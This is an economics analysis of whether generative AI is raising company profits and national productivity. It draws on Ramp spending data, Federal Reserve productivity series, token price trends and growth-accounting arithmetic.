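DeLong and Slok thus expect similar numbers but interpret them in opposite ways. Slok sees the missing profits as a warning that the technology may not be worth what it costs, while DeLong thinks the benefits go to people who don't pay for them. Even if DeLong is right, investors can't recover the cost of data centers from benefits that customers keep.

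DeLong's argument works best for free services such as search and chat. It is much weaker for the banks, hospitals and manufacturers in the S&P 493, which charge for what they sell. If AI makes car insurance cheaper, the price index for insurance falls, and measured real output goes up. His prediction is also hard to test with the usual data, because measured gains would also be small if AI were useless. A better test would be to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month, though people aren't very good at answering such questions.

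### Workers and owners

The labor share, the part of the economy's income that goes to workers, is a natural place to look for gains from AI in workers' pay. It falls when pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 53.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Star-Telegram. It averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s (S&P Global, 2026).

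Workers can gain even when the labor share falls. If the value produced per hour rises 3 percent and pay rises 1 percent, a labor share of 54 percent drops to about 53, but workers still earn 1 percent more. A falling share does mean that workers as a group didn't get most of the gains from AI and everything else combined. If AI raised pay at the S&P 493 enough to explain their flat margins, something else must have pushed the labor share down by even more.

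Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks have studied why the labor share fell. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, June 2026), New York Fed economists compared the years since the pandemic with earlier business cycles. They put the drop at 1.6 percentage points from the pre-pandemic level. The labor share usually jumps in a recession, because companies' income falls faster than their payrolls, and then declines during the recovery. The economists found that it followed much the same pattern this time.

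They then split the change between 2019 and 2024 into the part that happened within each of 14 broad sectors, such as retailers paying out less of what they earn, and the part that came from business moving toward sectors that already pay out less. Nearly all of the decline happened within sectors, as it had after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

Because the sectors are so broad, a few very successful companies could account for the result. If business moves from an ordinary retailer to Amazon, and Amazon pays out a smaller share of its income in wages, the resulting decline in the wage share counts as a decline within retail. This analysis can't distinguish a gain concentrated in a few companies from a small gain at every company.

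In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Boston Fed economists Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei directly tested two explanations for the drop in labor's share of income, using a much finer breakdown of industries and data up to 2025. They found that the drop was broad and that technological change played some role in it. They found less evidence that companies had simply gained more power to set prices, though technology may have given some companies that power.

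Of the two studies, this one better supports the view that owners are already profiting from AI, but the support is weak. "Technological change" covers warehouse robots and ordinary software as well as chatbots. Much of the decline also came when few firms were using AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the shift mostly predate AI and attributes them to capital spending, a decade of automation and slower hiring after the pandemic, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

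Owners could have gained what workers lost even though the S&P 493's margins didn't rise, because the effect on those margins would be small. The labor share is a fraction of value added, which is sales minus what a company buys from others. For a company whose value added is half its sales, 1.6 points of value added are 0.8 points of sales. Depreciation, interest and tax take some of that, so perhaps half a point reaches the net margin. Private companies and the Magnificent Seven also received some of the national total. A shift that pushed the labor share to a record low could therefore barely show on Slok's chart, which is another reason to doubt that the chart could reveal a modest gain from AI.

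Workers may also benefit from AI in ways that don't show up in their pay. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, 42 percent said that regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week, according to Rogelberg. Most had little or no guidance on how to use the time, and half weren't putting it into more strategic work. Some of the time presumably went into doing the job more carefully or going home earlier, which benefits employees but doesn't change the employer's profit margin.

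### What companies report about their own gains

The survey also shows how much reported gains can differ from financial results. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week, so if 42 percent of a company's staff save that much, the company frees up about 8 percent of its working time. In the example above, that is worth 2.5 before the cost of the AI, nearly three times the assumed saving. If the S&P 493 had used that much time to lower costs or raise sales, their margins would have risen visibly. Either the employees overestimated the time they saved, or most of that time produced no financial gain.

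Company statements have a similar weakness. Auditors check a company's profit, but usually not an executive's claim about hours saved by AI. Companies also choose which projects to discuss, and successes are easier to mention to investors. Many of the figures measure use rather than results. Ford has more than 1,000 cameras with AI vision systems making millions of inspections across 33 plants, but these figures don't show whether its cars have fewer defects. The company also hired 350 experienced engineers to train junior staff and repair AI tools that weren't working well.

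An accurate productivity figure can mislead when it leaves out costs. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, studied a division of the digital services company Ricoh that used AI to process insurance claims. The division's productivity tripled, but the project took about $500,000 in consultants' fees and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and the work became three times as expensive as having employees do it by hand. Headcount fell from 44 to 39. If each of those five jobs cost $80,000 a year, the company saved $400,000 a year in wages while paying $2.4 million a year in AI fees.

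Ricoh can still profit from tripled productivity if it gets more claims to process. The division's 39 people can each handle three times as many claims as before, so together they can process about 2.7 times its old volume. Until Ricoh gets that extra work, only the consultants and the AI supplier have gained.

A company's claim about savings from AI is more credible when the company reports the saving after all AI costs, compares it with a group of staff or offices that didn't get the tool, and identifies the line in its accounts where the saving appears. Few public claims meet all three tests. These claims are good evidence that AI can speed up particular tasks, but poor evidence of how much profit the S&P 493 have made from it. Surveys of returns don't settle that question either. Half of the companies KPMG surveyed couldn't show a return, while a much-disputed 2025 MIT study found a meaningful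 return at only 5 percent of companies with generative AI pilots. Much of that difference probably comes from what each survey counted as a return and which projects it covered.

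## What companies spend on AI

If AI brings ordinary companies no profit, they should eventually buy less of it. Slok thinks mainstream companies are already pulling back. But the Ramp data he cites better support his other claim, that spending keeps rising at venture-backed companies (startups that professional investors fund in exchange for shares).

### Whose payments Ramp records

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for paying bills and tracking expenses. Its data covers more than 70,000 businesses, according to Ramp's *Business spend signals*. Each month, the Ramp AI Index estimates what share of them paid for AI and how much they spent on it per employee.

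Even if every company in the S&P 500 used Ramp, they would make up only 0.7 percent of its customers. The average S&P 493 company has roughly 40,000 employees and $30 billion in sales, so the typical Ramp customer is a very different kind of business. Startups also strongly influence the totals because they buy so much AI. In April, Ramp (2026) reported that 80 percent of its venture-backed customers paid for AI.

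Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* argues that payments are better evidence than surveys, and payment records do avoid errors of memory. But they miss free tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The second omission probably matters most for large companies. For example, a bank that runs OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud pays Microsoft, and that payment can look like any other cloud bill.

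Ramp also sells a tool for managing token spending, so it stands to gain when finance departments worry about their AI bills. That is a reason to give its numbers more weight than titles such as *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, but not a reason to doubt the payment data.

### How many companies pay for AI

In September 2026, 55.9 percent of Ramp's business customers paid for AI. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put the share at 44.8 percent in October 2025, though Ramp has since revised its method.

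The US Census Bureau gets much lower numbers than Ramp. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks companies whether they used AI in any business function. In March 2026, 18.9 percent of companies said they had, while Ramp's figure was 50.4 percent. The most recent survey result, which TechInformed compared with Ramp's July figure, was 22 percent.

Most of the gap probably comes from who is in each sample. The Census survey represents American employers, most of them tiny, and counts a hair salon with three employees as much as a national bank. Surveys of individuals give a higher figure, partly because big companies employ so many people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites one in which about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025, when the Census figure for firms was about 18 percent.

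Both the Ramp and the Census figures are rising, and the St. Louis Fed finds that adoption is spreading fastest at large and medium-sized companies. Companies are therefore very unlikely to be giving up on AI in large numbers. They could still be cutting their budgets, because a company with one $20 subscription counts the same as one that spends millions.

### Two flat months and a new peak

On October 14, ten days before Slok's note, Ramp reported that token spending had barely grown for two months. Among the 1 percent of customers that spent the most on AI per employee, the median had fallen from $9,873 to $9,568 per employee a month.

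Slok's readers would have seen a drop of 3 percent, but Ramp often revises this number by far more. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put this group's August figure at $7,205. If the $9,873 is also for August, late transactions or a change of method raised the estimate by 37 percent in a month. Ramp warned in the same release that the top 1 percent are a small group whose figures are volatile, and that August is a slow month because many engineers are on vacation.

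The fall didn't last. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, the November release by Ramp's lead economist, reports that total AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October to a new peak. Three of the year's releases give these monthly figures per employee:

| Release | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $7,450 | $611 | $11.38 |
| August | $7,400 | $650 | $11.95 |
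| November | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

The June figures come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* and the August figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Because of the revisions, increases between releases are only approximate, and changes within a single release are more reliable. In October, spending rose 9 percent at the top 1 percent of firms, hardly changed at the top 10 percent, and rose 93 cents at the median firm.

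Kharazian calls growth at the median firm and the top 10 percent "relatively sluggish", which is true in dollars. But the median firm's 93-cent increase was a 6 percent rise in one month, and at that pace its spending would double in a year. One month is too short to establish a trend, though these figures show no sign that ordinary customers are cutting back.

The total can't show whether most customers are spending more or less, because they account for so little of it. One percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, get from Ramp's customers. Suppose these big spenders pay $80 million a month and everyone else pays $20 million. If the big spenders cut back by 2.5 percent and everyone else spends 10 percent more, it would be correct to report that total spending had stalled at $100 million, even though 99 percent of the companies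 had increased theirs.

Kharazian describes the top 1 percent as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The two flat months therefore mainly reflect what startups did and are poor evidence that mainstream companies are pulling back. If anything, they count against Slok's other claim, that startups are spending more and more, though the October rebound fits that claim.

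### Price and quantity

Spending on tokens is the price per token times the number of tokens. If a company buys 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million, it pays $100. If the price halves and the company buys 200 million, it still pays $100 but uses twice as much AI.

This is roughly what happened at Ramp's customers. The average price they paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. At the lower price, a customer has to buy 69 percent more tokens to spend the same amount. Kharazian then found that the price fell another 21 percent in a single month. Spending rose between 1 and 2 percent that month, so the number of tokens must have risen by nearly 30 percent, assuming the two figures cover about the same purchases.

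The average price a company pays per token can fall without any supplier cutting prices if the company shifts to cheaper models. Suppose it buys half of its tokens at $2 per million and half at 40 cents, for an average of $1.20. If it moves to a quarter at $2 and three-quarters at 40 cents, the average drops to 80 cents. Fortune (2026) reported such a shift among Ramp's customers. The share of tokens from frontier models, the most capable on sale, fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. Some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff.

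The shift explains only a small part of the lower average. Frontier models had 45 percent of tokens in early September and 67.7 percent of spending that month, so they cost about two and a half times as much per token as the rest. At that ratio, a drop in their share of tokens from 53 to 45 percent lowers the average price by about 7 percent. Most of the 41 percent decline must have other causes, such as the price cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced over the summer.

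The average also depends on what kind of tokens customers buy. Suppliers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and usually give a large discount on text it has read recently. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, gives the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5 at its July launch as $50 per million output tokens, while Ramp's customers paid an average of roughly $10 per million across all their Fable 5 tokens. An agent that rereads the same files at every step uses a huge number of cheap tokens, so 30 percent more tokens can mean much less than 30 percent more work.

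Fable 5's early sales give some support to Slok's statement that mainstream companies won't pay for the latest model. In its first month, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. But it cost twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens. In October, frontier models accounted for 69.5 percent of spending, slightly more than in September. Ramp's customers seem unwilling to buy much of the most expensive model but still pay extra for very good ones. Since most of that money comes from technology companies, it doesn't show what a hospital chain or a manufacturer would pay.

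### Why a 13-fold fall in cost doesn't cut bills 13-fold

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test for AI models falls about 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold in six months. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell only 1.7-fold between March and early September.

Epoch AI's number tracks the cheapest way to get a fixed level of performance, which can mean a lower price per token or a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer. Ramp's number is an average over everything its customers bought, including newer and better models. At Epoch AI's rate, a customer satisfied with the performance it had in March could have cut each $1.15 of its bill to about 32 cents. Most customers used some of the improvement to get better answers instead of lower bills.

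The 13-fold rate is an average over very different cases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two mathematics benchmarks, on which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other. Benchmarks also leave out much of what a company pays for, such as having someone check the output. A company's costs for a real task may therefore fall much more slowly.

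### Whether cheaper tokens lead to more spending

In June, Slok expected companies to respond to lower token prices by spending more. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing "Jevons paradox in action". The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Slok argued that companies likewise run more AI agents when tokens get cheaper. By then, the price of a token had dropped more than 90 percent since 2023, and an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

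By October he had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. The change is reasonable if demand has become less responsive to price. Economists measure this responsiveness with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. At an elasticity of −1, a small price change leaves spending the same. A 10 percent price cut increases spending if use rises by 20 percent, but reduces it if use rises by only 2 percent.

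Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) reports that spending is now also flat on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, and that the elasticity is approaching zero. An elasticity near zero would by itself make spending fall almost as fast as prices, so something other than price must be raising demand, perhaps new users or better models. Kedrosky cautions that OpenRouter is only a slice of the market and has many developers who want the newest models.

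The response to a single price cut can be misleading, because a discount can help one seller a lot without adding much to what customers spend in total. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* tracked two OpenAI models that were discounted last summer, from July 27 to August 14. Daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other, Luna, 13.8-fold, while use of a third OpenAI model, still at list price, rose only 1.1-fold. If Luna's discount was 80 percent, the size of the price cut Tunguz reports, spending on it nearly tripled. But most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other AI companies.

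### Use follows the working week

Slok's economic forecast depends on agentic AI not spreading widely. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, offers some evidence that it hasn't. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14.3 percent of the week's token use. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

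The first part of that conclusion is safer than the second. An employee can start an agent on Tuesday morning and not look at it until the evening. A customer service agent can work unsupervised and still be idle on Sundays because few customers write in. The falling share could even mean that AI is spreading, if the early users were startup engineers who work weekends and the newer ones are office workers who don't. Kharazian's figures by department weakly support this. Engineering teams still account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

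### Revenue at the companies that sell AI

If customers broadly cut back on AI, sellers' growth should eventually slow. In October, Ramp's customers spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI tokens and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic tokens than the month before. Over a full year, those rates would compound to 28 and 6 percent. By comparison, their monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, so growth has slowed severely even if October turns out to be an unusually weak month.

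Lower prices explain some of the stall in spending. Anthropic estimated in its IPO filing that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Ramp's data also covers only part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. Both companies have customers abroad and sell through cloud providers, and OpenAI has a huge number of consumer subscribers.

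Revenue for the whole industry looks much stronger. S&P Global (2026) expects the AI-related revenue of 58 companies to reach $1.354 trillion by the end of 2026, up from $468 billion at the end of 2023, growth of about 42 percent a year. But S&P Global attributes this year's upward revision to Nvidia, which sells chips to data center builders. Those sales depend on what the builders expect customers to buy later, and the gap between chip sales now and customer purchases later matters for the value of hyperscalers.

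The industry total also includes what AI companies pay each other. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending grows fourfold a year. That money is revenue for cloud and chip companies even if manufacturers buy no more tokens than before. Sales of AI can therefore boom while spending by business customers plateaus, so the boom doesn't show whether the S&P 493 are spending more on AI.

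### How much there is to pull back from

The sums that most companies spend on AI are too small to weigh on anyone's margins. For a company with 40,000 employees and $30 billion in sales, the three levels in Ramp's November release would cost:

| Monthly spending per employee | Cost per year | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $16.32 (median firm) | $8 million | 0.03% |
| $801 (top 10%) | $380 million | 1.3% |
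| $10,200 (top 1%) | $4.9 billion | 16% |

At the top level of spending, a company with a 10 percent margin would spend more on AI than it makes in profit. Only a startup funded by investors or a firm that mainly sells software could consider that. At the median level, doubling or canceling the AI budget would not visibly change the company's margin. Even if each dollar spent on AI returned ten, the margin would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

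A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) suggests that most firms don't spend much more on AI per employee than Ramp's median customer, though large companies might. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, or about $17 a month, which is very close to Ramp's median. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee, which would be about 0.4 percent of sales at the company in the table.

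Companies with less patient owners also seem to spend little. TechInformed reports that among businesses that pay for AI, the median spend is $76 per employee a month at venture-backed ones but only $7 at those owned by private equity funds, which tend to buy established companies and watch their costs closely. This elevenfold gap is the best support for Slok's contrast between startups and the mainstream. But it doesn't show that the companies owned by private equity have cut back, because they may never have spent much.

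A few large companies have started to ration AI. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber, which belongs to the S&P 493, capped employees' AI use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in four months. Amazon closed an internal ranking of token use because employees were running pointless tasks to climb it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

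Rationing doesn't have to mean lower spending. Uber was on course to spend three times its budget, so a cap at twice the budget would cut its use by a third but still leave it far over budget. Closing Amazon's ranking probably cut unnecessary token use.

In the data, AI spending by the heaviest spenders, most of them venture-backed, was flat in August and September and rose modestly in October. Cheaper tokens let their use keep growing throughout. The median Ramp customer spends very little on AI but is slowly spending more. No comparable data exist for the S&P 493. Some of those companies are clearly watching their AI bills more closely, but Slok's claim that companies are "pulling back" is a guess about the rest, and rising adoption at large companies makes it doubtful.

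## AI in the national productivity statistics

Slok bases his statement that AI hasn't raised productivity on a quarterly series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The version he uses fell 0.42 percent in the year to June 2026, according to the bank's *Total Factor Productivity*. But labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rose about 2 percent in the same businesses over that year.

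The national productivity figures combine Big Tech with nearly all other American businesses, so unlike Slok's company data, they can't show a gap between the two.

### How the series works

Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, starts from the standard formula of growth accounting, in which TFP stands for total factor productivity:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

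The shares are the parts of business income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Capital includes buildings, machines and software. Labor is hours worked, adjusted for workers' skills and experience. Suppose output grows 3 percent, capital 4 percent and labor 1 percent, and capital's share is 40 percent. Capital accounts for 1.6 points of the growth and labor for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for TFP. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of better technology and management as well as any errors in the other numbers.

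TFP suits Slok's question fairly well because it counts only what AI adds beyond its cost. Suppose an insurer pays $10 million for an AI system and can then handle $10 million more business with the same staff. If the supplier uses $10 million worth of engineers and computers to provide the system, the economy gets $10 million more output from $10 million more input, and TFP doesn't change. If the insurer can instead handle $30 million more business, the additional $20 million raises TFP, even if the insurer passes the whole gain on to customers through lower premiums and its profit margin doesn't rise.

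Slok's version makes one more subtraction:

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

Utilization is how intensively companies use the workers and machines they already have. Nobody measures it directly, so the San Francisco Fed infers it mainly from hours per worker. A factory with a rush of orders usually asks for overtime before it hires, and its workers also work faster and run the machines longer each day. When hours per worker rise above their trend, the Fed assumes that effort and machine time have risen too, and it subtracts the estimated effect from productivity growth so that a busy year doesn't look like a technological advance.

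The latest four quarters show how much depends on it. These are annualized growth rates in percent:

| Quarter | Labor productivity | TFP | Utilization | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.55 | 3.52 | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.32 | −2.13 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | −0.34 | 1.85 | −2.19 |
| Average | 2.04 | 1.10 | 1.51 | −0.42 |

Labor productivity grew 2.0 percent. Higher utilization contributed 1.5 points of that, and more capital per hour and changes in the mix of workers contributed 0.9. TFP adjusted for utilization subtracted 0.4. TFP therefore rose 1.1 percent before the adjustment and fell 0.4 percent after it, and the adjustment relies on an estimate of how hard people worked.

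That estimate could be off in an unusual job market. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that employers added only 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July. If a company stops replacing people who leave and gives the rest AI tools and slightly longer hours, the method will attribute some of AI's contribution to effort. I doubt this explains a gap of 1.5 points, since ordinary understaffing also means longer hours with few new hires.

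### Why labor productivity looks better

Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 1.0 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. Pearce's company data show a similar acceleration. But the 2010s are a very low baseline. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) describes them as the slowest decade for productivity growth since the Second World War.

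Labor productivity can rise without any gain in TFP if companies give their workers more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. With capital's share at 40 percent, 10 percent more capital per hour raises output per hour by about 4 percent. The formula credits all of that gain to capital, because the companies had to pay for the equipment. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster argue that capital deepening helps explain why the two measures have moved apart during the boom in AI investment.

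Li compares three periods, in percent a year:

| Period | Output per hour | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but adjusted TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Capital and utilization account for most of the rest. Adjusted TFP growth still rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7 percent, so "no signs" describes the past year more accurately than the whole period since ChatGPT.

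Luck finds in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that capital has been growing more slowly. This seems to contradict Li, but both can be right if labor growth has slowed even more. For example, if capital growth falls from 3.0 to 2.8 percent while labor growth falls from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, growth in capital per unit of labor rises from 1.5 to 2.3 percent. Luck calculates that the slowdown in labor growth is enough to explain the entire measured pickup in TFP. On this reading, American businesses have mainly kept production growing while adding fewer workers, rather than speeding it up. AI might be one reason they could do so, but weak hiring has other possible causes.

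The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which doesn't adjust for utilization, gets higher figures. Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running — But It’s Losing Some Steam* reports that TFP contributed 1.5 percentage points of the 3.0 percent growth in labor productivity in 2024, and 0.8 points of the 2.2 percent growth in 2025. TFP growth thus nearly halved in a year when more companies began using AI.

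### A rise that began too early

Like the growth in Pearce's data, this acceleration began about three years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so generative AI can't explain all of it. Combining Li's figures with the official average gives productivity growth of very roughly 1.7 percent a year from the end of 2019 to early 2023, and 2.8 percent from then until the end of 2025. The first rate was already well above that of the 2010s. The second is weaker evidence for an AI effect than it looks, because it is measured from an unusually weak quarter and much of the growth came when few companies used AI. Growth slowed sharply in the first half of 2026, when many more companies were using it.

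Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier developments. But they expect large and lasting effects, so their paper supports Slok's description of the data more than his doubts about the future.

If AI had caused the pickup, the industries that use it most should have contributed more than before. Li checked the four industries with the highest adoption, comparing their contributions in 2024 and 2025 with those from 2006 to 2019. Professional services contributed more, but information, finance and education did not.

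Newer figures for the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, are much stronger. According to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), the sector's output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector has 1.8 percent of American jobs but produces around 5.5 percent of GDP, so six extra points of growth there add a substantial amount, about 0.3 points, to national productivity growth. However, some of the sector's companies sell AI or the computing behind it, so this fits Slok's view that only the sellers of AI have gained from it.

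### Revisions

The official numbers change a good deal after their first publication. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of labor productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The estimate for the second quarter rose from 1.4 percent in August, according to Newsroom America, to 2.1 percent by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

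Revisions can change even long-run averages of productivity growth. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average annual growth for the business cycle that began in 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because people worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had previously estimated. That revision of 0.2 percentage points a year is as large as some estimates of the total that AI will add to annual productivity growth.

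Twelve days after Slok's note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of third-quarter productivity. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. If capital and the mix of workers contributed about as much as in the previous year, unadjusted TFP grew at a rate of about 2.7 percent. The adjusted series would then turn positive again unless utilization also jumped. But over a full year, productivity grew by an ordinary 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

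### How large an effect to look for

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published a simple way to estimate AI's effect in 2024:

gain in TFP = share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

Daron Acemoglu treated about 20 percent of work, by value, as exposed to AI, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. Based on early experiments, he assumed that AI would cut labor costs on these tasks by 27 percent. Labor is only a little over half of the tasks' total cost, so the overall saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

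The formula is still useful, but the inputs are from 2024. Carollo and colleagues note that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, which probably raises both the share of work affected and the saving. If companies used AI for all of the exposed 20 percent and saved 30 percent, the gain would be 6 percent over ten years. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research, which may matter more than doing existing work more cheaply.

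Apollo published its own review of the studies nine months before Slok wrote "zero". Slok, Shah and Galwankar (2026) listed estimates ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to 0.3 to 0.6 points in a 2024 study by the economist Antonin Bergeaud, who assumed that business would shift toward the most productive firms. Baker points out in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* that even Bergeaud's estimate, the highest on the list, doesn't amount to a productivity boom.

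Two budget forecasters give estimates nearer the low end. Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*, reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts the gain at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, and the Congressional Budget Office at 0.1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a far larger effect in January, when he said that AI could raise GDP growth to between 5 and 10 percent a year.

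How long would it take to see gains of these sizes? An earlier version of the San Francisco Fed page shows adjusted TFP growth swinging from −1.63 to 4.99 percent within 2023. Across those four quarters and the latest four, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, is about 2.5 points. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of quarters, so an effect of a given size stands out from the noise, at twice the standard error, after roughly this long:

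| Effect | Points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 1,300 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | about 600 |
| Penn Wharton, high end | 0.2 | about 160 |
| Bergeaud, high end | 0.6 | about 17 |
| A repeat of 1996–2004 | 1.5 | about 3 |

This crude calculation treats the quarters as independent and assumes that we know how fast TFP would have grown without AI. Errors that reverse in the next quarter would shorten the time needed to detect a gain, and slow swings in the economy would lengthen it. But the main result doesn't depend on these details. If a boom like that of the late 1990s had begun in 2023, it could already be visible in Slok's series, and growth at Amodei's rate would be visible within about a year. The gains that most of the economists in Apollo's review expected are too small to distinguish from no gain in this series.

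Workers' reports of time saved suggest an effect somewhere in between. Slok and colleagues cite estimates that generative AI saved 1.7 percent of all working hours in August 2025. If people had turned all that time into extra output, labor productivity would have gained about 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. They surely didn't, but even half that gain would be several times Acemoglu's figure and still too small to detect in the national data.

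### Solow's remark and the J-curve

Robert Solow, who developed the growth-accounting formula in the 1950s, wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Slok quoted this in *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, his Apollo note of February 14, 2026, and said the same was true of AI. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that St. Louis Fed researchers searched 490,000 earnings calls and found a surge in talk about AI and productivity without a matching rise in the productivity data.

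Solow's remark stopped being true about nine years later, when the boom of 1996 to 2004 began. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in the bank's *The AI Moment?* (2026) that the data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity. Later revisions showed that the acceleration had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had suspected this because the official figures didn't match what companies were telling him.

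Abdelrahman and Foerster tested how closely the present resembles that period, using a statistical model that sorts history into stretches of fast and slow growth. With data through 2025, the estimated probability that the economy was in a fast stretch was 57 percent based on labor productivity, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. With data only through 1997, the results were also uncertain, and the probability was again higher based on labor productivity. The similarity is mildly encouraging, but a slow period with a temporary investment boom could produce the same pattern, and adjusted TFP has since fallen for two quarters in a row.

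The J-curve is one possible explanation for such delays. In a 2021 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major new technology requires a lot of investment that statisticians don't count, such as retraining staff and redesigning work. National accounts record a new server as investment, but treat the weeks employees spend reorganizing a claims department as labor that produced nothing.

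Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and five of them spend two years redesigning its work around AI.

- In the first year, measured output falls from 100 to 95 with the same labor, so measured productivity drops 5 percent. True output hasn't fallen, because the five are building something of value.
- In the second year, measured output stays at 95 and measured productivity growth is zero.
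- In the third year, the five return to their usual work and the new process adds 4 units. Output jumps to 104, and measured productivity rises 9.5 percent.

The statistics first understate productivity growth and then overstate it, because part of the late jump is a return on two years of uncounted investment. They understate growth only while that investment is increasing as a share of output, as in the first year. In the second year the company invests the same amount, so measured growth is correct.

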